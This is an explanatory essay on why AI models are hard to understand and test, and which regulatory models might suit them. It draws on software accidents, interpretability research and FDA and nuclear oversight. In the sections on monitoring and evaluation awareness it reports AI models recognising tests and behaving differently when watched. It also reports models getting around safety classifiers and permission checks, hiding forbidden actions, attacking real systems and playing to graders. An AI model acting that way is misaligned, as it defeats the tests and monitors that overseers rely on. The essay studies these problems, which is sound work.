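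In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that makers could lose effective control of their machines even if people remained free to criticise them. He argued that a computer acts so quickly that it may have finished by the time someone understands what it is doing and objects. One of his examples was a draughts (checkers) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program scored each position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces, and after some hours of adjusting the weights from experience, it could beat Samuel.

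Samuel published a rebuttal that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and works no magic, and that its conclusions are only the logical consequences of the program and data that people put into it. He was right about the logic, but that does not answer Wiener, because a program's results can follow strictly from its instructions without anyone having foreseen them, just as a beginner can know the rules of chess without knowing who will win. Samuel could check any one of his program's calculations, but he could not have done them all in time to stop a bad move.

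Samuel wrote his program largely by himself. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a more ordinary problem in a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) called "Incomprehensible Programs". He wrote that many people build a large program over many years, each patching what earlier programmers left behind. By the time an organisation depends on the program, the original programmers have often left, and nobody knows all the rules by which it reaches its decisions. People become afraid to change it because a repair in one place may break something elsewhere. Anyone could in principle read the whole program, but it is too long for one person to keep in mind.

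### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. It could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target was not in place. An older model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that prevented the strong beam from firing without the target. The Therac-25's designers removed these interlocks and relied on software, much of it from the Therac-20. As Leveson explains, the Therac-20's software had contained the same errors, but its hardware made them harmless. The older machine's good safety record was therefore no evidence that its software was safe.

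One of the errors was a few characters long. During set-up, the software repeatedly checked a number stored in memory, and any value except zero meant that it still had to verify the position of the equipment. To keep the number from being zero, the programmer had the software add one to it on every pass. But the number occupied a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine could fire without the target. To trigger the error, a tester would have had to press the button on exactly the right pass.

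The manufacturer's fault tree put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at about 4 in a billion, but the company did not justify this number and left out programming errors. After the second overdose, it changed a switch and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed. Leveson writes that in every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used a similar calculation to argue that the accident could not happen.

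### What software shares with steam engines

In her paper on boilers, Leveson compared early software with high-pressure steam. Methods of writing software lagged behind computer hardware, as boilers had lagged behind engines. Engineers in both fields added safety devices before they understood what caused accidents, and owners blamed operators for design faults. She did not want society to give up either technology. She recommended simple designs, and contrasted a Canadian reactor's shutdown software, about 6,000 lines long, with the 100,000 lines planned for the Sizewell B reactor in England.

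Software has no safety margin comparable to a boiler's. A boiler with walls twice as thick can withstand about twice the pressure, so a cautious engineer can allow for unknown dangers, as DuPont did with its extra tubes. But one wrong character can completely change what a program does, and a spare copy doesn't help because it contains the same error.

Aircraft makers tried to get round this by having separate teams write versions of the same program and putting each answer to a vote among the versions. That works only if the versions fail independently. Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight tested this assumption in the 1980s. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same description, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than chance would explain, probably because people find the same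 parts of a problem difficult.

Software can rarely be tested on every possible input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take 585 years.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal verification, someone describes a program and a desired property in exact mathematical terms, then proves that the program has the property for every input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

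With AI, such proofs take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and in some cases had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) had explained that AI is well suited to this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it does not matter if the model writes nonsense.

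The proofs cover less than the phrase "verified software" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover crashes and similar errors in 239 test programs built from the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's proof for the messaging app Signal, which extends to individual machine instructions. But according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), that proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

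*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that a proof also depends on whether the mathematical description matches the real machine, and that people have found bugs in verified systems. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification, argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. For example, the Therac-25's program did not crash when its counter returned to zero, so a proof that it never crashed would not have helped the patients. Trying to prove that the strong beam never fires without the target would have exposed the error, but someone would first have had to think of proving that. Leveson believes that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements of this sort rather than from mistakes in implementing them.

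Even so, for 239 programs, engineers can now predict one important kind of behaviour on far more inputs than anyone could test. This has not helped them explain that behaviour as well as they can predict it, because no one will read 180 million lines of proof. The method suits ordinary software, where "never crashes" has an exact meaning, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful chatbot answer.

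## What developers do and do not understand about AI models

Claude could prove things about software libraries because every instruction in them has an exact meaning that a programmer chose. Nobody chooses an AI model's parameters that way. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its researchers publish their work on the subject, opens by saying of AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Amodei was arguing for more research, so he had a reason to stress this ignorance, although a company that sells AI also has reasons to play it down. He is roughly right about the present, but his historical claim is doubtful.

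### Grown more than built

A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a language model summarises a financial report, nobody can say precisely why it picked one word over another. Amodei explains the difference by quoting his co-founder Chris Olah, who says AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the overall design, the data and the training method, but the mechanisms that produce the model's output emerge during training.

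In a footnote, Amodei accepts that people understand many other systems in principle but not in detail, and lists economies, snowflakes, human evolution and the development of the brain. Nobody manufactures those, so they don't refute a claim about technology. Crops are a better counterexample. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years by keeping seed from the best plants, but biologists only began to agree on the laws of heredity in 1900. Breeders later used radiation to produce mutant crops and sold them without knowing which genes had changed.

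Breeders could manage despite this ignorance because a new variety of wheat may yield more or resist a disease, but its uses stay the same. A new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, so experience with older models is a weaker guide to what it can do.

Alan Turing expected this kind of ignorance in a 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, and wrote that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary programming, he noted, people try to know clearly what the machine is doing at each moment. Turing was describing a program that nobody would write in full, unlike the programs that later worried Wiener and Weizenbaum, which people had written themselves. He added that the teacher might still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, which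 is what matters most to a regulator.

### What the developer can see

Developers know a model's architecture, which is usually a transformer, a 2017 design in which the network works out how each word relates to the others around it. They know the training method and broadly what the data contained, though the data now includes text that other AI models wrote. They also know every parameter and can record every calculation.

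An AI model's calculations are too numerous to serve as an explanation of its output. A model with 175 billion parameters performs about 350 billion operations to produce one word fragment. A person checking one operation per second would need about 11,000 years to confirm that the arithmetic was correct, and still wouldn't know why it led to that fragment.

Developers also cannot reliably predict what a model will do in a new situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's tests published with it, describes how the company tested an early version for 24 hours before most of its staff could use it. The company wanted to know whether the model might damage its internal systems, and could not settle the question by studying the design. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low" in its *System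 Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

This lack of understanding can make it impossible to comply with a regulation. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain some mortgage decisions, so they cannot make those decisions with a model that nobody can explain.

In an AI model, the unexplained mechanism is inside the product itself. With medicines, it was mostly in the patient's body. Chemists knew how the 21 atoms of an aspirin molecule fitted together long before anyone knew what the molecule did in the body. Engineers had designed a reactor's parts and knew the physics, but they could not foresee every way the parts might interact.

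| | Aspirin before 1971 | Three Mile Island's reactor | An AI model today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the working mechanism came from | The patient's body | Engineers' designs | Training |
| Could experts explain its normal behaviour? | No | Yes | Only small parts of it |
| Could they observe the inside at work? | Barely | Through instruments, some of them misleading | Completely |
| Main basis for predicting behaviour in new conditions | Trials and experience | Calculation and tests | Tests and experience with earlier models |

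AI has an advantage in the third row because researchers can run the same model a million times and change a single number each time, which pharmacologists cannot do with a patient. This is why Amodei urges neuroscientists in particular to join the field. Scientists may therefore need much less time to explain a given model than the 74 years they needed for aspirin, although the developer may withdraw the model before they finish.

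### Features and circuits

As a model processes text, each stage of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these to activity in a brain. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

They began with models that recognise images, in which some individual units, called neurons, each respond to one recognisable thing. One neuron responded to cars, for example, and relied partly on other neurons that responded to wheels. In language models, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each. This is possible because a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another,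 but for vastly more at nearly right angles. Concepts stored along those directions interfere with one another only slightly, as long as few of them are active at once.

To separate the concepts, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f, which is zero or more, is the strength of that direction in the current text. During training, the researchers minimise

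(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The second term penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As a result, nearly all the f's are zero for any given text. The remaining directions often have a recognisable meaning, and researchers call them features. Examples include one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent.

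Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Researchers can also alter a feature and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

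A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out part of a task. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model might simply have memorised the answer. Researchers instead found these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates a feature for Dallas.
2. A circuit for location then activates a feature for Texas, a word that does not appear in the question.
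3. The features for Texas and for "capital" together activate one for Austin, which the model gives as its answer.

Anthropic's researchers tested this explanation in 2025 by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly using a shortcut even on this simple question. Still, they can describe a mechanism for this answer, which nobody could do for aspirin's effects until 1971. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but when he wrote, researchers had found only a small number by hand.

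A newer method translates activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a model. One writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being accurate or readable, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. They also asked AI agents to work out what was wrong with a deliberately flawed model, and agents with this tool did better than those using the alternatives.

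### From explaining models to monitoring them

In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of developing interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting a problem requires less understanding than explaining a whole model, and the company's researchers have since moved further towards detection. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team no longer focuses mainly on fully explaining how models work. It now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

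Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and translating its activations into text is more practical. Anthropic already relies on such tools for some of its monitoring, although Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Models are becoming harder to monitor from what they write, because they can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Lindsey points to incidents in which Claude and other AI models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to each one.

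Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the older programme is still viable, since researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match the model's workings more closely. It also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. The hay fever drug terfenadine supports this view, because pharmacologists who knew which enzyme broke it down could predict dangerous combinations they had never seen.

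A steamboat engineer with a reliable water gauge could have prevented many explosions without knowing why low water caused them. Similarly, a developer that releases a new AI model every few months has good reason to look for reliable warning signs before trying to explain fully how the model works. Regulators can probably expect more warnings based on a model's internal activity, but not a full explanation of any leading model in the near future.

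### Models that can tell a test from real use

Regulators could accept knowing little about how AI models work if tests were trustworthy, as they do with medicines. A boiler that holds 165 psi during an inspection will also hold it when no inspector is present. But AI models sometimes show signs that they can tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so they may behave differently when tested. The term does not imply that a model is conscious.

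Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) acknowledges that recent models can easily distinguish many of the company's tests from at least some kinds of real use. One test simulated a pharmacy that was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called this a "classic agentic safety test" and considered the correct behaviour for the test. It decided to alert someone but not to intervene itself. That may also be the right decision in a real pharmacy, but the test is poor evidence that the model would do the same there.

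Two outside summaries of Anthropic's system cards give figures for how common this is. *Evaluation Awareness* gives one for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), gives figures for four later models, taken from the November card for Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Share of test transcripts | What the researchers counted |
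|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 29% | Internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | Internal signs of test awareness that affected a concrete choice |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | Same as Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | Same as Opus 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Same as Opus 5 |

The April figure is not comparable with the others because it counts something broader. For the later models, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, a judge scored it from 1 to 10, and the percentages are the share that scored 6 or more. As cheema complains, they don't measure how much better or worse the awareness made the model behave, if it had any effect.

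Measurements of test awareness are uncertain. Anthropic compared three methods on Mythos 5. Its researchers looked for patterns of activations associated with testing, translated activations into text, and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the situation had been a test. All three methods gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, so they probably measure something real. But their results agreed only weakly, which could mean that there are several kinds of test awareness or that some of the methods are poor.

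The June card also describes a behavioural experiment in which researchers suppressed three patterns of activations associated with testing or observation, across 200 scenarios. Suppressing one pattern, which came from examples of an AI acting differently when watched, had a clear effect. Mythos 5 less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved somewhat more, for instance by accepting claims of authorisation that it could not verify. As a control, the researchers suppressed patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing some of these affected misbehaviour about as much, so part of the increase may come simply from interfering with the model. Power-seeking and help with weapons stayed rare throughout.

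So far, researchers have much better evidence that models recognise tests than that this recognition changes their behaviour in serious ways. Anthropic remains fairly confident in its tests, partly because its earlier models behaved in real use broadly as it had expected from the tests.

### Volkswagen and penicillin

Regulators have dealt before with a product that could detect a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised an official emissions test. One clue it used was that the car's wheels were turning while nobody moved the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and the company admitted the deception in September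 2015.

Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software did because they had designed it to cheat. Investigators could look for the instructions, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. Nothing in Anthropic's system cards suggests that anyone set out to make a model recognise tests, so there are no such instructions to find, and there may be nobody to charge. From 2017, the EU required road tests for new car models, a remedy that does not depend on anyone's intentions. AI developers can likewise study how their models behave in real use as well as in laboratory tests.

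Antibiotic resistance is an earlier example of a technology causing a harmful response that nobody designed. Penicillin kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. The bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the resistant share of staphylococcal infections at a London hospital rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Training could have a similar effect on AI. If a developer penalises only the misbehaviour that its graders notice, the model may learn to behave well only when there are signs that it is being graded.

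Anthropic found some evidence that a version of Mythos 5 was taking a grader into account. The signs increased during training, mainly in coding tasks where the model could exploit the grading. When researchers suppressed the relevant activations, the model scored lower for behaviour, but the differences they saw were mostly in presentation. For example, it drew less attention to its own good conduct.

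For testing, the most important difference between AI models and bacteria is that a model's test results may not show how it will behave in use. A resistant bacterium survives penicillin both in a patient and in a laboratory dish, so a doctor can send a sample to the laboratory and usually trust the result.

People also respond to being tested, which is why drug researchers try not to let patients know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. But the pill itself works the same way whether or not it is being tested. AI models may be the first widely sold products that can respond to signs of a test without anyone having designed them to do so. This ability is more likely to be new in the history of technology than the ignorance Amodei described, though its practical importance depends on how much the models' behaviour changes.

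### A billion requests a day

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100,000 requests and finds no seriously harmful answers. By the rule of three from drug trials, the rate of harmful answers is probably no higher than 3 in 100,000. If the public sends the model a billion requests a day, it could still give 30,000 harmful answers a day. To rule out a rate above one a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

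Running three billion tests on a model is more feasible than running a drug trial with three billion patients. If each test involves 1,000 word fragments and the model has 175 billion parameters, the tests would take about 10²⁴ FLOP in total, a tenth of the EU's threshold for training compute. Other AI models would have to check the answers, and any kind of harm they failed to detect would not be counted.

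Even rare misbehaviour can add up to many cases. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Staff use a model differently from the public, so the public rate may differ, but a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 cases in a billion outputs.

The rule also assumes that the product stays the same, which is less true of AI than of medicines. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within five months. A single version of a model is even more constant than a pill, since its parameters don't change, but the company can change the safeguards around it between releases, as it did with Fable's biology blocks in August.

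A bigger problem is that the tests may not be independent. If the 100,000 test requests are variations on 500 situations, the developer may in effect have run only 500 tests. The upper limit then rises to 3 in 500, or six million harmful answers a day. Failures in real use are not independent either, because every copy of a model has the same flaws, and a person who finds a way past its safeguards can tell thousands of others.

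Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. Users think of requests that the developer did not, and attackers search deliberately for the ones that fail. Evaluation awareness creates a further difference that the developer may not be able to see. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share a of n tests, chosen at random. Only the remaining tests provide any evidence, so the upper limit becomes

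p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − a))

If *a* were 0.43, the figure for Mythos 5.2, the limit for 100,000 tests would rise from 30,000 harmful answers per day to about 53,000. If *a* were 0.99, the limit would be three million.

In practice, models recognise some kinds of test more often than others. Anthropic measured higher awareness of being tested in more suspicious scenarios, and the most suspicious included one in which the tester tried to get the model to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Developers most need reliable results in cases like that. If a model recognised every test of some dangerous behaviour, no number of tests could set a limit on how often that behaviour occurs outside tests.

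Anthropic suggests that a real situation of that kind might also look like a test to the model, which might then behave as it did in the test. The company cannot yet check this because it has no reliable source of records from comparably serious real situations.

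## Drug approval and nuclear oversight as models for AI rules

Drug regulators and nuclear engineers also rely on imperfect tests, yet they have built systems that keep the public fairly safe. Many people want to copy those systems for AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to US senators creating an agency to license the most capable models. Within a week, he and two OpenAI colleagues had also proposed an international body like the IAEA. Whether such systems would work for AI depends on whether AI shares the conditions that drug and nuclear oversight relied on.

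### An FDA for AI

The comparison with medicine appeals to people because drugs, like AI, can be useful, dangerous and hard to explain. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects several proposals, including one, co-written by Stuart Russell, for drug-style trials of algorithms.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, develops this idea in detail. They start from how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers. Under their plan, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and could release the model only after satisfying the regulator that it was safe. Outside auditors would check the developer's evidence. A company that wanted to use the model for something sensitive might need a second approval from the agency responsible for that field. After release, developers would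 have to report accidents and near misses, and withdraw a model that proved harmful. Stein and Dunlop think a European AI regulator would need far more staff and funding than Britain's civil aviation regulator, which has over 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million.

The AI Now Institute is less sure that a regulator should approve whole models. It thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications best, because a reviewer can check whether a product does its particular job safely. To approve the underlying model, the reviewer would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which may be impossible. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that the FDA mostly assesses devices for narrow purposes, and that its methods might miss a model's unexpected abilities.

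The two institutes' positions are easier to reconcile if model approval covers only a short list of severe harms, such as help with making a pathogen, and existing agencies continue to regulate uses like lending.

### What drug approval depends on

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined drug approval as a model for AI rules in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may proceed. This system works for drugs because of several conditions that AI only partly meets.

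Drug approval depends first on a fixed product. A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. A customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter the risk. Someone has to decide which changes create a new product. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application, while Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. If each version needed a review that long, the approved model would be obsolete when it went on sale, but if changes needed no review, people would soon be using a different model from the one approved.

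Drug approval also assumes a defined use and a measurable outcome. Doctors prescribe drugs for other uses about a fifth of the time, but even then the regulator knows what kind of harm to expect. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades learning to measure the damage. AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests covered the scenarios people had thought of, and none included a severe enough fall in house prices.

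Finally, the regulator needs the power to block sales. The AI Now Institute considers this the main source of the FDA's strength and finds the agency much weaker once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 which found that five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. The largest AI companies can treat a fine as a business expense, but they could not ignore a ban on release. Lawmakers could grant this power. In June 2026, the US government used export controls, which were designed for another purpose, to take Fable and Mythos off the market for over two weeks.

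Blocking sales protects people from a bad drug because a rejected drug does no harm on the shelf. An AI model can do harm before it is released. Someone may steal it, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should sometimes need approval before training a model. A regulator could probably enforce that for the largest models, because the companies that rent out computing power can see when a customer starts a very large training run.

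Drug regulators also get a lot of help from doctors, who have a duty to their patients, and from insurers, who can refuse to pay for a drug they think is useless. An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants has no comparable duty to them, and the applicants may not know that it used AI.

Two advantages of drug approval might still carry over to AI. First, Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with an agency they will soon need again. AI developers would need their regulator again within months. Second, approval might produce information. The law professor Amy Kapczynski, who advised the AI Now Institute, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, approval might make AI less opaque, so opacity would be a poor reason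 to reject approval. But the history of medicines only partly supports this, because the 1962 law forced companies to find out whether their drugs worked but not why.

Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson expect licensing to bring "technological stagnation". Stein and Dunlop worry that only the largest companies could afford to comply, so they suggest lighter requirements for companies with few users. This is sensible for most harms, but less so when a small company's model could help someone make a weapon.

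### Licences and safety cases

Nuclear regulation puts the burden of proof on the operator, much as drug approval puts it on the manufacturer. But reactors can't be tested in large trials as drugs can, so the operator relies more on argument. In many countries the operator makes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and location.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those about domestic safety rules are the most optimistic. Some recommend that developers prove certain risks are below limits set in advance. Others propose a single regulator with expert staff, which would test the most dangerous abilities itself and leave checks on security and management to private auditors.

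A reactor's safety case works because engineers broadly agree on how reactors fail. The worst accidents happen when the fuel gets too hot, so the designer lists the events that could stop the cooling, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and shows what would happen after each. Experts have argued for decades about the probabilities involved, but much less about what belongs on the list. AI has no such list. A chatbot may tell a patient the wrong dose, help a thief or delete a company's files, and these failures have little in common.

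Developers can still make a safety case about one harm at a time. The easiest argument is that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. If a model fails at several necessary steps in making a pathogen, it probably can't guide a beginner through all of them. This argument stops working as models improve. Anthropic could not use it for hacking once Mythos Preview proved unusually good at finding security flaws, and had to rely on safeguards instead. A safety case then has to show that the safeguards will hold, and that a single cleverly worded prompt won't get past both the model's training and the classifiers. The hardest claim to support is that a model would behave well even without safeguards, since it may behave well in tests partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

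Nuclear regulators have another tool that works without a complete list of possible failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors in offices at power stations. They can see daily work there but report to managers elsewhere. Something similar would probably be easier to arrange for AI than a full safety case, since a few companies do most of the advanced work. Jared Kaplan raised a version of this idea in his reply to OpenAI.

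### An international agency for AI

The IAEA can check whether countries keep their nuclear commitments because it can measure their uranium and plutonium. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both pointed to the agency as a model for AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) objected that the two technologies are very different.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy without limit. They also point out that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually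 with its quality. A country that can't get the best AI may therefore do well enough with the second best.

The usual reply is that regulators could control advanced chips as they do uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this is a bottleneck but think it is temporary, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China. Hatz adds two limits that supporters of chip controls also recognise. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to find, and once someone has published a trained model, others can use it without repeating the training.

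Some arithmetic shows both the promise of counting chips and the problem with it. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40% of that during training, then a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP needs

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. They would fill a large building and draw tens of megawatts, which is hard to hide. But if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI's researchers estimated, then three years later about 1,300 of the same chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. A plutonium bomb, by contrast, still takes kilograms of plutonium.

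By counting chips, inspectors could therefore learn who is training the most advanced models, but not who can train a model that was advanced three years ago. That information may still be useful. Mauricio Baker, in one of the works Hatz reviews, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, provided governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early.

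Vermeer had reached a similar view in RAND's 2024 comparison of four technologies. He thinks a nuclear-style system might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. Minimal-risk AI could have light rules like the internet's. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he prefers genetic engineering as a model and advises caution about copying the rules for encryption. This is a useful way to sort AI systems, but as training gets cheaper, the same dangerous ability moves from the first group to the last. A nuclear-style agency would therefore also need a plan for abilities it can no longer contain.

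### What a poor analogy can still teach

Hatz argues that critics of the nuclear comparison often miss its purpose. Many scholars use it either to borrow concepts, such as deterrence, that help them describe rivalry between states, or to find mistakes to avoid, rather than to find an institution to copy. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946 partly because it seemed to lock in American dominance, and a rival would probably see an AI agreement that froze one country's lead the same way. Soviet spies also got into the Manhattan Project, so a developer should not delay safety work in the belief that secrecy will preserve its lead. Governments also seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international authority, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI harder to dismiss as absurd.

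Hatz is right that none of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. But they support a weaker conclusion than the one Altman and Hassabis drew. History can help a government avoid a bad treaty without showing that a good one is possible. The review also included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it was likely to find that the comparison had some value.

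### Inspection and insurance

California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Keith Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, compares the bill with early industrial laws.

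The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. In 2024 the two conditions were roughly equivalent. But analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of a training run that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model of that size would then have fallen outside the bill because it cost too little to train, though it would be no less dangerous. The bill let officials change the threshold for operations but not lower the one for cost.

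Keith Lindsey compares the California bill to the steamboat law of 1838 because both left important details for later. The 1838 law, for example, left inspectors to decide what "safe" meant. The comparison is a little unfair, because each inspector in 1838 decided alone, whereas California would have had one board overseeing the rules for everyone. That is closer to the Steamboat Inspection Service of 1871, which Lindsey admires and which was a central agency with power to make safety rules and license crews.

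The note's comparison with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 is more convincing. That law required companies to describe a medicine's ingredients truthfully but not to show that it was safe or effective. Similarly, S.B. 1047 identified dangerous models by what went into them. Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 3% of the operations in the bill's threshold, yet R1 beat recent leading models on one benchmark.

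Lindsey's example of the opposite mistake is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had steam engines of 12 to 14 tons in mind, but the restrictions also applied to the first light motor cars and stayed in force until 1896. People often say the restrictions lost Britain its lead in cars, though Lindsey does not try to prove it.

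Boilers had a second set of inspectors, who worked for insurance companies. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion has reason to look for rust, and it can charge careless owners more. Inspection by insurers needs no new law, and it has begun for AI on a small scale. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, has a standard for certifying them. Accountants now offer this certification alongside ordinary security audits, with new tests every quarter.

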